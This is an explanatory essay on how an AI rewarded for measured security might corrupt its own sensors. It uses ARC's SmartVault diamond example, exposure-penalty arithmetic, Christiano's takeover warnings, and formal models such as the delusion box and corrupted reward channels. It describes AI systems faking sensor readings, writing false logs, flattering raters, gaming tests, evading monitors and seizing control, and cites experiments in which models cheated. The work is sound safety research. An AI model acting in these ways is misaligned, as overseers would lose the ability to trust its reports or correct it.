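# Sensor Hacking and Apparent Security: Why an AI Rewarded for Measured Security May Corrupt Its Own Sensors

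## Measured security, real security and the vault example

Sensor tampering is any action that makes an instrument's readings look good by breaking their normal link to the facts. Sensor hacking is tampering through software or data. People who put an AI system in charge of guarding something usually judge its work through sensors, which here include cameras, alarms, logs, software tests and human inspectors' written reports. The worry in AI safety is that a capable enough system might be able to change the output of those sensors.

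The standard example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It first appeared in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems doing what people intend.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects one diamond. It has a vast number of sensors and actuators (parts a computer can move or switch, such as doors and traps), and the right combination of commands can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so they let an AI control them.

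That AI has two main parts, a predictor and a planner. The predictor is a learned model that takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate plan, which is a sequence of actuator commands, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out the plan. The planner searches through candidate plans and picks the one whose predicted footage scores best.

The scores are based on human judgments. People can follow some plans command by command, but many are much too complicated for that. They can still watch the predicted video and say whether it shows a good outcome. The developers then train another model to forecast these judgments, and the search uses that model's forecasts as scores.

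One planning cycle runs like this:

1. The camera supplies its footage up to the present moment.
2. The planner proposes a plan, perhaps thousands of commands long.
3. The predictor computes the video that the camera would record under that plan.
4. The scoring model rates the video as the human judges would.
5. The planner notes the score and goes back to step 2 with another plan.
6. When the search ends, the vault executes the plan with the highest score.

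At step 3, the predictor may well have to work out where the diamond ends up, since that affects what the camera will record. But at step 4, the scoring model receives only the predicted video. Suppose that under one plan the diamond stays on its pedestal, and under another a burglar steals it and a glass copy stands in its place. If the two predicted videos match, the two plans get the same score. Steps 5 and 6 cannot correct this, because by then the planner is comparing only scores.

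Christiano and colleagues call the scenario a caricature. They let the reader imagine that the planner tries plans by brute force and that the vault takes all its actions at once, whereas a realistic system would alternate between acting and planning and rely on learned shortcuts. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it provides no evidence about how any existing machine behaves, but it makes step 4 easy to see.

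### Real and measured security

Real security is the chance that the protected thing is in fact safe. Measured security, or apparent security, is how safe it looks according to the readings. For a plan *a*, real security is the probability

P(diamond safe | *a*),

and measured security is the average score that the readings would earn,

E[*J*(readings) | *a*],

where *J* stands for the judges' scoring rule and E for the average over everything that might happen once the vault acts. The planner maximises its estimate of the second quantity. The whereabouts of the diamond affect that quantity only by way of the readings. As long as the camera shows a diamond when there is one and an empty pedestal when there isn't, the two quantities rise and fall together, which is why people install cameras at all.

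Whether a diamond is "in fact safe" can sometimes be a philosophical question. Christiano and colleagues mention a thief who replaces a diamond's atoms one at a time over many years. They set such cases aside and work with a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one. Anyone who understood those events would readily say the diamond was not safe.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) also makes the distinction in a yes-or-no form. Each case has one ground-truth label, which records whether the desired outcome happened, and several measurements that are meant to indicate whether it did. A case in which all the measurements are positive is called a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't. A robbed vault is a fake positive if every screen still shows a diamond.

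The same gap can appear outside the vault example. Roger and colleagues mention a code-writing model that forces its tests to pass without finishing the program they are meant to check. *REALab* (2020) describes an AI economist whose economic indicators look fine while the true economy slumps.

Many AI systems have no separate planner, and in these the gap between measured and real security arises during training. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a program turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that earned high reward more likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the source of the reward into a reward function, which does the arithmetic, and a mechanism that collects sensory data for it. The paper also distinguishes the intended reward, which would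 encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the system actually receives.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the vault story with an AI that plays through millions of simulated break-ins. After each one, a human looks at the screen and presses a reward lever if the diamond appears there or a punishment lever if it doesn't. The human's lever replaces the scoring model in ARC's version, and it too depends only on the picture.

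Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Sensor tampering is one form of it, but other forms leave the sensor readings accurate. If the score depends only on the diamond staying in view, an AI could seal the vault so thoroughly that the owner can never get the diamond back, and the footage would still accurately show the diamond in place. An AI could also leave the sensors alone and rewrite the program that computes the score. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses "reward tampering" only for interference with the reward calculation, and "measurement tampering" for interference with the sensors or data collection.

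### How a good picture can part from the facts

Christiano and colleagues are concerned with protecting more than diamonds. They imagine a powerful AI whose job is to keep people safe, and cameras that show people living the lives they want. A viewer will naturally assume that these people have what they need, go about their normal business, and are being recorded by working cameras. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage. The table follows their order, from the data outwards into the world, and adds a counterpart for the vault.

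| What goes wrong | With people on camera | In the vault | State of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | The data in the record do not come from the camera | Yesterday's footage plays on a loop | Works, but its footage never reaches the record |
| The instrument | The camera's photodetectors fail | The detectors no longer respond to the room, and another signal sets the pixels | Broken |
| The view | The camera faces a moving picture of a person | A photograph of the diamond covers the lens | Intact |
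| The objects | The figures are automata that look human | A glass copy sits on the pedestal | Intact |
| The behaviour | The people are actors who have learned to look happy | A guard under threat waves at the camera and writes "all well" in the log | Intact |

In the sixth entry on their list, the original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons. By that point, even a visitor standing in the room might notice nothing.

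Looped footage comes from a hacked sensor, because someone has interfered with the data between the lens and the record. Cutting the detector's wires and feeding in a false signal is a more physical form of sensor tampering. The photograph, the glass copy and the frightened guard are façades, which are staged scenes that an intact sensor records accurately.

The word "intact" is meant literally. The lens focuses light reflected from the glass copy, the detector turns it into pixel values and the computer stores them. A technician who took the camera apart would find nothing wrong with it, and an auditor who traced the file would correctly conclude that it came from that camera at that hour. The failure happens outside the camera, when the owner sees a bright, faceted shape and infers that it is a diamond. That inference was sound while the diamond was the only such shape likely to be on the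 pedestal.

Defining tampering as damage to a sensor would miss some cases. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a picture held up in front of a camera. Most people would want to call this tampering, although the camera still relates to the scene exactly as before. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task, rather than to the world as a whole. Some changes in that relationship are harmless, as when a robot turns its head and gets a different view. Tampering begins when the system pushes the relationship outside the range that the designers intended.

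They also suggest, loosely, defining the relationship by changing the feature that matters and seeing what happens to the reading. For the vault, this means asking whether the picture would have been different if the diamond had been somewhere else a moment ago. It would have been if the camera was working and nothing had replaced the diamond, but not if the camera was showing looped footage, had a photograph over its lens, or was filming a glass copy. The question therefore detects both hacked sensors and façades, which inspecting the hardware could not do. It does not settle the intended range, which designers may never have written down.

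A plan can also use both methods at once. Roger and colleagues built a toy vault in Python, a list that initially contains a Diamond object. "Protector" code runs first, then "robber" code, and then code that measures the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one of their examples, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond. It also overwrites the shine function to always return the diamond's value, and the description to always mention a diamond. The robber then removes the real diamond. All three measurements still come out positive. The shine and description readings come from hacked sensors, but the hardness test runs as written and correctly reports the rock's hardness.

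Human inspectors are vulnerable in the same ways. ARC counts a person who visits the vault and reports what they find as another sensor. In its worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself, which would be sensor hacking. If the visitor sees the glass copy and honestly reports a diamond, they have been fooled by a façade.

### Accidents and outside attackers

Sensors also fail without tampering. Lenses fog up and cables work loose, which usually produces a black screen, noise or a gap in the record. Christiano and colleagues point out that a false but normal-looking scene takes a lot of effort to produce. Someone who replaces people with moving pictures could show almost anything, so the footage will look like ordinary life only if somebody worked to make it look that way.

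This is a useful but imperfect sign of tampering, because a camera that accidentally freezes on its last good frame will also keep showing a diamond after the diamond is gone. The cause of the false reading is a more reliable way to tell tampering from accident. A frozen camera makes the vault look secure by chance, since it would have frozen even if the picture had shown an empty pedestal, whereas a planner that tampers chooses its plan because of how the predicted footage looks. A system can also tamper by exploiting an accidental fault. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

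Spoofing by outsiders is a separate research field. *Assistant professor in CSSE exposes vulnerability in AI-powered security cameras* (McAdory, 2025) reports that Yazhou Tu and Eftakhar Ahmed Arnob of Auburn University showed that lasers can distort the view from security cameras. Duke University's *WARNING* describes a related attack on driverless cars, in which a laser aimed at the car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light) adds a few false points and can lead the car into dangerous decisions. In both cases an attacker feeds false readings to a system that would do its job better without them. In the sensor tampering discussed here, the system under evaluation causes the false readings itself, possibly by the same physical method, and they raise its score.

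The vault example can blur this distinction. In the Astral Codex Ten version, a simulated thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and escapes with the stone, and the human at the lever, who sees a diamond, rewards the AI. The essay warns against concluding that the thief outwitted the AI, which might be able to stop the thief easily but is rewarded for letting the trick go ahead. ARC's report allows for both a robber who tampers with the camera and a SmartVault whose own actions do the tampering. Whether the tampering counts as the AI's seems to depend on which plans it could choose from. If it could have stopped the robber but chose a plan that let the photograph go up because the predicted footage looked good, then the tampering is part of its plan, even if the robber carried it out.

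### What people disagree about

None of this settles whether an AI would corrupt its sensors. One argument is that a strong enough search for good readings will favour plans that corrupt the sensors. To work out when this is true, theorists have built formal models of agents that can alter their own observations. People who take the danger seriously disagree about the remedy. Some would make the sensors too hard to fool, for example by adding cameras. ARC's 2021 report proposes getting the system to reveal what it knows about the diamond. Others think that training need not produce a system that pursues good readings.

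Two further disputes depend on evidence. The first is over what trained systems have done when they could alter their own measurements, and the second is over whether tampering leaves a recognisable trace inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* looks for a way to distinguish a predictor's forecast that the diamond will stay put from its forecast that someone will tamper with the cameras. The Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests a reason for hope: honest readings are consistent with each other because the world is consistent, while the readings in a "convincing fiction" are consistent because someone designed them to be. It also says it is unclear whether that difference is enough to avoid sensor tampering.

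## Why maximising the readings favours corrupting the sensors

The vault's planner executes whichever plan has the best predicted readings. That plan will corrupt the sensors if four premises hold:

1. The AI can affect its sensors, or the scene in front of them.
2. The score depends on the readings, perhaps less the cost of running the plan, and not on the facts behind them.
3. Some tampering plan scores higher than every honest plan, because its readings look better or because it gets equally good readings more cheaply.
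4. The search is wide enough to find such a plan, and the predictor forecasts its readings correctly.

"Honest" here means only that a plan doesn't interfere with the normal link between readings and facts. If the search finds a tampering plan that outscores every honest one, the planner will choose it, because it picks the highest-scoring plan it has found. It would choose a better lock for the same reason, without any wish to deceive. The choice to tamper follows from the premises, so rejecting that conclusion means rejecting at least one of them.

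The second premise is close to ordinary practice. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) points out that machine learning reinforces whatever scores well on measures such as user ratings and unit tests. Most of these measures, Rogero adds, stand in for something people care about more, such as code that works. The first premise becomes easier to meet as the measuring apparatus grows. *REALab* imagines an AI trading firm that discovers subtle ways to change the function computing its net profit. The paper says tampering is especially likely when feedback comes from a large, complicated system and people can't easily tell whether that system is working.

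Systems without a separate planner can meet the premises too. According to the Alignment Research Center, the problem can arise if engineers build an algorithm that plans using a predictor, or if training produces a neural network that selects its actions in a similar way internally. When training selects the behaviour, the fourth premise is about which behaviours the system tries while its developers are still rewarding it.

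### The ceiling on honest readings

If nobody has interfered with the camera or the pedestal, the camera shows a diamond only when the diamond is there. The measured security of a plan that leaves both alone therefore can't exceed its real security. No plan can make the diamond completely secure, because doors jam and thieves sometimes bring tools that nobody planned for. If the best possible defence keeps the diamond 97% of the time, measured security can be at most 0.97 without tampering.

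A faked reading does not face the same hazards as a real defence. Looped footage looks the same however skilled the burglar is, because it does not depend on where the diamond ends up. Fakes can still fail, for example if the loop stutters or the thief steals the glass copy as well. But the argument holds if just one fake works more reliably than the best real defence, and the difficulty of guarding diamonds does not rule that out.

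A planner that takes the maximum will choose a façade over the best honest plan whether the façade scores a thousandth of a point higher or half a point higher. When the readings are equal, penalties for the actions themselves can decide the choice. If running the doors and traps subtracts 0.05 from the score and playing a loop subtracts 0.001, the planner will choose the loop even if both plans show a diamond equally often.

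### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the AI faces a single theft attempt. The best honest plan keeps the diamond in the vault with probability 0.97, and the camera shows it with the same probability. Another plan sets up a façade, which raises the probability that the camera shows a diamond to 0.995. But the real diamond stays in the vault with probability only 0.40, because effort that could have gone into the doors went into the façade.

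| Plan | Measured security | Real security |
|---|---|---|
| Best honest defence | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Façade | 0.995 | 0.40 |
| Change if the planner picks the façade | +0.025 | −0.57 |

The planner picks the façade, gaining 0.025 in measured security while the owner loses 0.57 in real security, almost 23 times as much. The planner compares only scores, so the figure of 0.40 has no effect on its choice.

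Small differences per attempt also add up over a long record. Suppose there are ten independent attempts, each with the same odds. The honest plan produces an unbroken run of good readings about 74% of the time, and the façade plan about 95% of the time. The real diamond has about a one in ten thousand chance of surviving all ten attempts under the façade plan.

The example assumes that the vault can either defend the diamond or fake the picture, but not both. A planner that could do both without weakening either would keep the fake as a backup for when the defence failed. The numbers in the table imply that the fake works about 99.2% of the time when the diamond is gone. Adding it to the honest defence would raise measured security to about 0.9998, the highest score of all, while real security stayed at 0.97. Thefts would be no more common, but the owner would almost never find out about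 one.

That arrangement is fragile, though, because real defence has very little effect on the score once a good fake is in place. Raising real security from 0.40 to 0.97 then adds less than 0.005 to measured security. If running the better defence uses resources worth more than that gain, the planner drops it.

### What exposure changes

Overseers sometimes catch a fake. Let *d* be the probability that they expose the façade, and let −*L* be the score they give it when they do, so that *L* is the penalty. The façade's expected score is then

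(1 − *d*)(0.995) − *dL*.

The honest plan still scores 0.97, assuming that the overseers never accuse it wrongly. It wins when

*d* > 0.025 / (0.995 + *L*).

If exposure carries no penalty beyond a score of zero (*L* = 0), the overseers must expose the façade more than 2.5% of the time. If *L* = 1, the threshold falls to 1.25%. Both rates look easy to achieve, so a vault owner with a decent inspector might feel safe.

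Now suppose that stronger thieves arrive and the best honest plan keeps the diamond only 80% of the time. If the façade works as well as before, the required exposure rates rise to 19.6% and 9.8%. In general, if the façade scores *F* when nobody exposes it and the best honest plan scores *H*, the honest plan scores higher on average when the exposure rate *d* is greater than (*F* − *H*)/(*F* + *L*). A harder task lowers *H*, which raises this threshold.

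| Best honest score | Exposure needed, *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.23% |
| 0.80 | 19.6% | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.50 | 49.7% | 24.8% | 4.5% |

The last column overstates how well large penalties work because it assumes the overseers never accuse an honest plan. Suppose they wrongly accuse the honest plan 1% of the time and apply the same penalty. With an honest ceiling of 0.97 and *L* = 10, the exposure rate needed to favour honesty rises from 0.23% to about 1.2%. As *L* grows, this threshold approaches the false-accusation rate. If the overseers accuse honest plans as often as they expose façades, no penalty, however large, will make honesty the better-rewarded choice.

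Economists have studied this kind of trade-off for decades as a problem of law enforcement. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) considers an AI agent that has no authorised way to do a task, earns nothing by stopping and risks only the task's reward. It shows that an unauthorised attempt is never worse for the agent than stopping, provided the attempt itself doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. In the vault, these conditions mean that *H* and *L* are both zero, and faking keeps its advantage unless exposure is certain.

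Training can also change *d*. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that receive a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If breaking a rule still increases total reward after penalties, optimisation can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around. Baum argues that further training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor. An overseer who measured a 5% exposure rate at the start of training could not assume it would still be 5% at the end.

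The penalty also applies only to the cases that somebody catches. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* observes that punishing an AI for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, and predicts that the AI will become motivated to avoid getting caught. Comparing the plans' scores shows that a penalty does not lower the score of a façade that nobody can expose. It does not establish the essay's prediction, because it concerns which plan scores best, not what a trained system comes to want.

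Some experimental evidence supports the claim that harder tasks make cheating more likely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five language models play three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, with ten runs of each combination. For example, they made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. They gave the models two ways to cheat by planting a hidden file containing the answer and a bug in the game's code. For most models and games, the share of runs with cheating rose steadily with difficulty. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found a similar tendency when eight models attempted twenty programming tasks.

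These results are only indirect evidence about the vault, because reading a hidden answer is different from altering a sensor. One finding also fits poorly with a simple account of incentives. When Roth and colleagues told the models that failure would bring punishment or replacement, the rate of cheating hardly changed, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less. If those models had been weighing gains against penalties as in the formula, a harsher penalty for failure should have made cheating more attractive.

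### How wide the search has to be

None of the above matters if the planner never comes across a façade. Suppose that one candidate plan in a million tampers successfully, and that the planner draws its candidates at random. The chance that a search of *n* plans includes at least one tampering plan is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*.

If one plan in a million tampers with the sensors, a search of 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding at least one that does. A search of ten million has about a 99.995% chance, and will find ten on average. The sensors, the scoring rule and the share of tampering plans are the same in both searches, so the outcome depends on the amount of searching. Tampering is predictable in the sense that anyone who knows the share of tampering plans and the size of the search can say how likely the planner is to find one, though nobody can say in advance which trick it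 will find.

The next table combines this calculation with the two plans from the worked example. It assumes that nobody exposes the façade and that the owner supplies the best honest plan at the start, so every search includes that plan.

| Random plans searched | Chance of finding a façade | Average measured security | Average real security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.972 | 0.916 |
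| 1 million | 63.2% | 0.986 | 0.610 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.995 | 0.400 |

An owner who saw only the third column would conclude that buying more computing power was making the vault safer. In a more realistic search, the early gains could be real, since a small search may find better and better honest plans before it reaches its first façade. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern in methods that select among a model's outputs. The true reward may rise at first as selection gets stronger, then fall once selection passes a threshold. The paper also lists cases in which the true reward keeps rising.

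*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) spells out the dependence on search for "best-of-n" selection, in which a program draws *n* outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and how many outputs the program draws. This method can only return outputs that the model produces, so if the model never produces tampering plans, drawing more outputs won't find one.

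Showing that the share is zero is much harder than showing that it is small. In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic counted 45 cases of reward tampering in 32,768 trials of one model, and none in 100,000 trials of another that it had trained only to be helpful. The second result is reassuring for many uses. But if a model tampered once in a million trials, a run of 100,000 would still show no tampering about nine times in ten, so we can infer little from such a result about a system that will consider ten million plans.

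Capable planners also build on plans that have scored well so far, rather than drawing plans at random, and this can raise the share of tampering plans among those they consider. If it raised the share from one in a million to one in a thousand, a search of only 1,000 plans would find at least one tampering plan about 63% of the time.

The Alignment Research Center thinks sensors should be much easier to protect against random actions than against a powerful AI, and hopes to protect them well enough that no tampering happens by accident. Its post gives two reasons to doubt this. A planner that proposes coherent actions is more likely to do the job, but also more likely to tamper successfully. And one simple plan is always available, which is to build another agent to do the tampering.

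One precaution would be not to build planners that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the danger, but they worry that such planners may be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build one. The wide search that finds a façade also lets the vault stop a sophisticated robbery.

### Ordinary settings where a premise fails

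Most automated systems do not meet all four premises. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature is scored against a thermometer it cannot affect, so it can't improve its score by warming the thermometer. The first premise is false for this model, and would remain false however well the model searched.

The second premise fails when overseers judge the plan as well as its results. Someone who reads every line of a short script can reject one that overwrites its own tests, even if all the tests pass. The premise also fails, in a way, when a system gives weight to an instruction that its score does not reflect. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a test that contradicted the specification. Among the five models that cheated, a single sentence stating whether the test or the specification had priority reduced cheating from 88% of runs to none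 in 280. In the puzzle games, Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban on cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

For easy jobs the third premise is usually the false one. A program that has to sort a list can do so correctly every time, so its honest score is already perfect and faking can't raise it. The same is true of guarding something that nobody wants to steal. Faking can still win in such cases if it uses fewer resources and the score takes resource use into account, but a short sorting program already uses about as few as any method could.

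The fourth premise does not hold for a commercial burglar alarm that chooses among six preset responses, provided that none of them interferes with the camera. It also does not hold for a planner whose predictor misjudges the effects of tampering. A predictor trained only on footage from working cameras may wrongly forecast that cutting the cable and feeding in a false signal will produce a black screen. The planner will then reject a plan that would have scored very well. This protection lasts only until the predictor learns how the wiring works, and that knowledge would also help with honest defence.

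### Christiano's statements of the argument

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was the first author of its vault report, made a broader version of the argument two years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, with goals that are harder to measure, such as actually preventing crime. People already find the measurable kind easier to pursue, and he argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it lets them try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions.

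One of his examples is a police force that sets out to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. It may start by catching criminals, but he predicts that it will eventually create a false sense of security, including by hiding its own failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. An officer who deletes a complaint has tampered with the record, while citizens too frightened to complain are a façade, more like the vault's frightened guard.

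The essay describes a society-wide process involving many companies, agencies and machines, and it offers no experiment or formal model. Christiano expects that people will manage for a while by noticing bad measures and replacing them, until the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct. He also says the concerns are not new.

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a different danger, that training might come across AI policies that seek influence for its own sake. These would score well because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen. He is somewhat reassured because training modifies successful policies gradually, so it might settle on ones that do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. The four premises about the vault require only a search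 and a score, not influence-seeking of this kind.

Christiano's December 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center gives the most compact version of the argument, as a conditional. "If tampering with sensors is easier than actually achieving our goals", then people may inadvertently build very powerful systems that take creative actions to corrupt their measurements. The condition corresponds to the third premise. Christiano does not assert there that it holds, and he goes on to discuss ways of making it false. He calls this one of the conceptually cleanest problems in alignment and expects similar dynamics in realistic failures, even if those are messier.

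In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, given two months later, Christiano (2023) described ways to corrupt a measurement, from mild to extreme. In the mildest case, an AI flatters the people who rate it. In more serious cases, it writes code that breaks the tests, creates false logs to hide errors, or replaces the software that people would use to investigate a server. In the most extreme case, AI systems collectively take control away from humans so that nobody can go back and lower the scores.

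An audience member asked why an AI would keep moving towards the dangerous end. Christiano answered that it probably wouldn't move steadily. If people eventually discover a false log and punish the AI for it, then creating the log was a mistake even for an AI that only wants high scores. In the worked example's terms, half-measures have a high *d*. After enough punishment, a system might learn not to tamper, or to tamper only where nobody will ever find out, and he said it was unclear which one training would produce. At the time he called the whole problem plausible, and thought that if it was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance.

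By November 2026 he sounded far more alarmed, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the warning for Forbes Australia and connected it to how developers train AI on people's ratings. That method rewards a high score, which is different from teaching a system to help people, and Field writes that AI systems are learning to game the grading.

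*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

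Those figures depend heavily on how soon Christiano expects AI to surpass people at almost everything, and he told Patel that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. The figures don't come from the argument about sensors, which would be equally valid if powerful planners were a century away. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

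## What formal models prove about agents that can alter their observations

The four premises about the vault specify when a planner will pick a tampering plan. They don't settle whether an agent with a different aim would do the same, or whether an agent that aimed at the diamond's real safety would avoid the problem. Researchers have studied both questions with mathematical models of agents, which also help designers identify which part of a system they would have to change.

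### The delusion box

In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI treats every program that could have produced its observations so far as a possible description of its environment, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the best expected result across all of them. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

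The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a small program that the box runs on each incoming observation before the agent receives it. At first the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs anything. Nothing in the outside world can read the program. In the vault, the box would be everything between the pedestal and the record, if the AI could reprogram all of it and nobody could check.

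Ring and Orseau gave the box to four kinds of agent.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number that arrives with its observations | Sets the number to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Getting, as early as possible, observations that count as success | Outputs those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Outputs a sequence that is easy to predict |
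| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out, by weight | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Suppose it gives this probability *P*, and expects an honest reward of *r* on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box earns at least *P* on average. Acting honestly earns at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if we assume a perfect honest reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*), and may use it at lower values. This threshold is about 97% with the vault's honest ceiling of 0.97, and about 67% if the best defence works only half the time, so the agent needs less confidence that the box exists when the honest job is harder.

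The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because the value of its goal halves with every step of delay. If honest success takes ten steps and faked success takes three, the agent will choose to fake it when the probability that faking works is above 1 in 128.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from footage that it wrote itself. Such footage is the same whatever is happening on the pedestal, so it can't help the agent tell apart environments that differ there. Like the other three agents, this one has a utility that depends only on its history of actions and observations. A score based on readings therefore rewards faking only when the agent can write readings that score well, and this agent's self-written readings score badly.

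Ring and Orseau argued this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and expected the learning version to behave similarly. They presented most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proved that a knowledge-seeking agent explores optimally in the long run, for some ways of weighing the future. These results would not help the vault's owner much, because a knowledge-seeking vault would leave the camera alone but have no reason to guard the diamond. It might learn more by letting the burglars in.

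The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their own observations of the world, so they can no longer see what is happening in it. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite only its reward number and keep observing everything else. Likewise, an AI in the vault whose score comes from one camera, but which steers by other sensors, can loop that camera's footage and still track the burglar.

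Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simple special case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because its reward is already perfect and it can lose that reward only if something changes the agent.

### Rewards that arrive corrupted

Ring and Orseau's agents have explored enough to know what the box does, but an agent may be unable to tell which of its readings are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this case.

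They started from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They added a corruption function, which converts the true reward in a state into the reward that the agent observes there:

observed reward in state *s* = *C*(*s*, true reward in state *s*).

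In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, *C* returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Everywhere else, it may return the true reward unchanged. The paper measures an agent's failure by its regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

The first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption could both be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent could have. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed but the corruption makes the observed rewards the same.

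In a two-state version of the vault, the AI either guards the diamond or plays looped footage and leaves the door open. The observed reward is 1 in both states. There are two possible worlds. In the first, the true reward is 1 for guarding and 0 for looping, and in the second these values are reversed. The AI sees the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share *x* of its time guarding, its average true reward is *x* in the first world and 1 − *x* in the second. It therefore can't average more than one half in both, while an agent that knew which world it was in would get 1 in either.

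The AI can't learn from its rewards that the mirror world, where playing a loop protects diamonds, is absurd, so somebody has to build that knowledge in. Everitt and colleagues called the theorem unsurprising and used it as a reason to look for realistic assumptions.

An agent can still fail almost completely if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward and maximises its best estimate of the latter. The 2017 paper shows this under easy conditions, where only a limited number of states can be corrupt, most states have a fairly good true reward, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. With *n* states that might be corrupt, there are cases where the agent's long-run regret is 1 − 1/*n* per step, which is 0.99 for a hundred states. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one whose observed reward looks most promising, but it cannot tell whether that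 state is corrupt.

This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how often it would happen. But it does show that even an AI that aimed at the diamond's real safety, but learned about the diamond only through a camera it couldn't check, could settle on a plan under which the camera was wrong.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence against a falsely high reward in a corrupt state. The paper's alternative, decoupled feedback, helps by letting an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. For example, a supervisor might evaluate the shower while the robot is in the kitchen.

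The smallest case has two states, of which at most one is corrupt. If the reports from both states agree that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the agent can believe them, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent receives information about each state only from that state. It would observe the same 0 and 1, but couldn't tell whether the readings are right, both states are worth 0, or both are worth 1.

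Suppose that up to *q* states may be corrupt. An agent that explores everywhere can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. When it relies on many states, it takes a majority vote of their observations. For example, if two of the vault's observation posts might be unreliable, the owner needs five posts.

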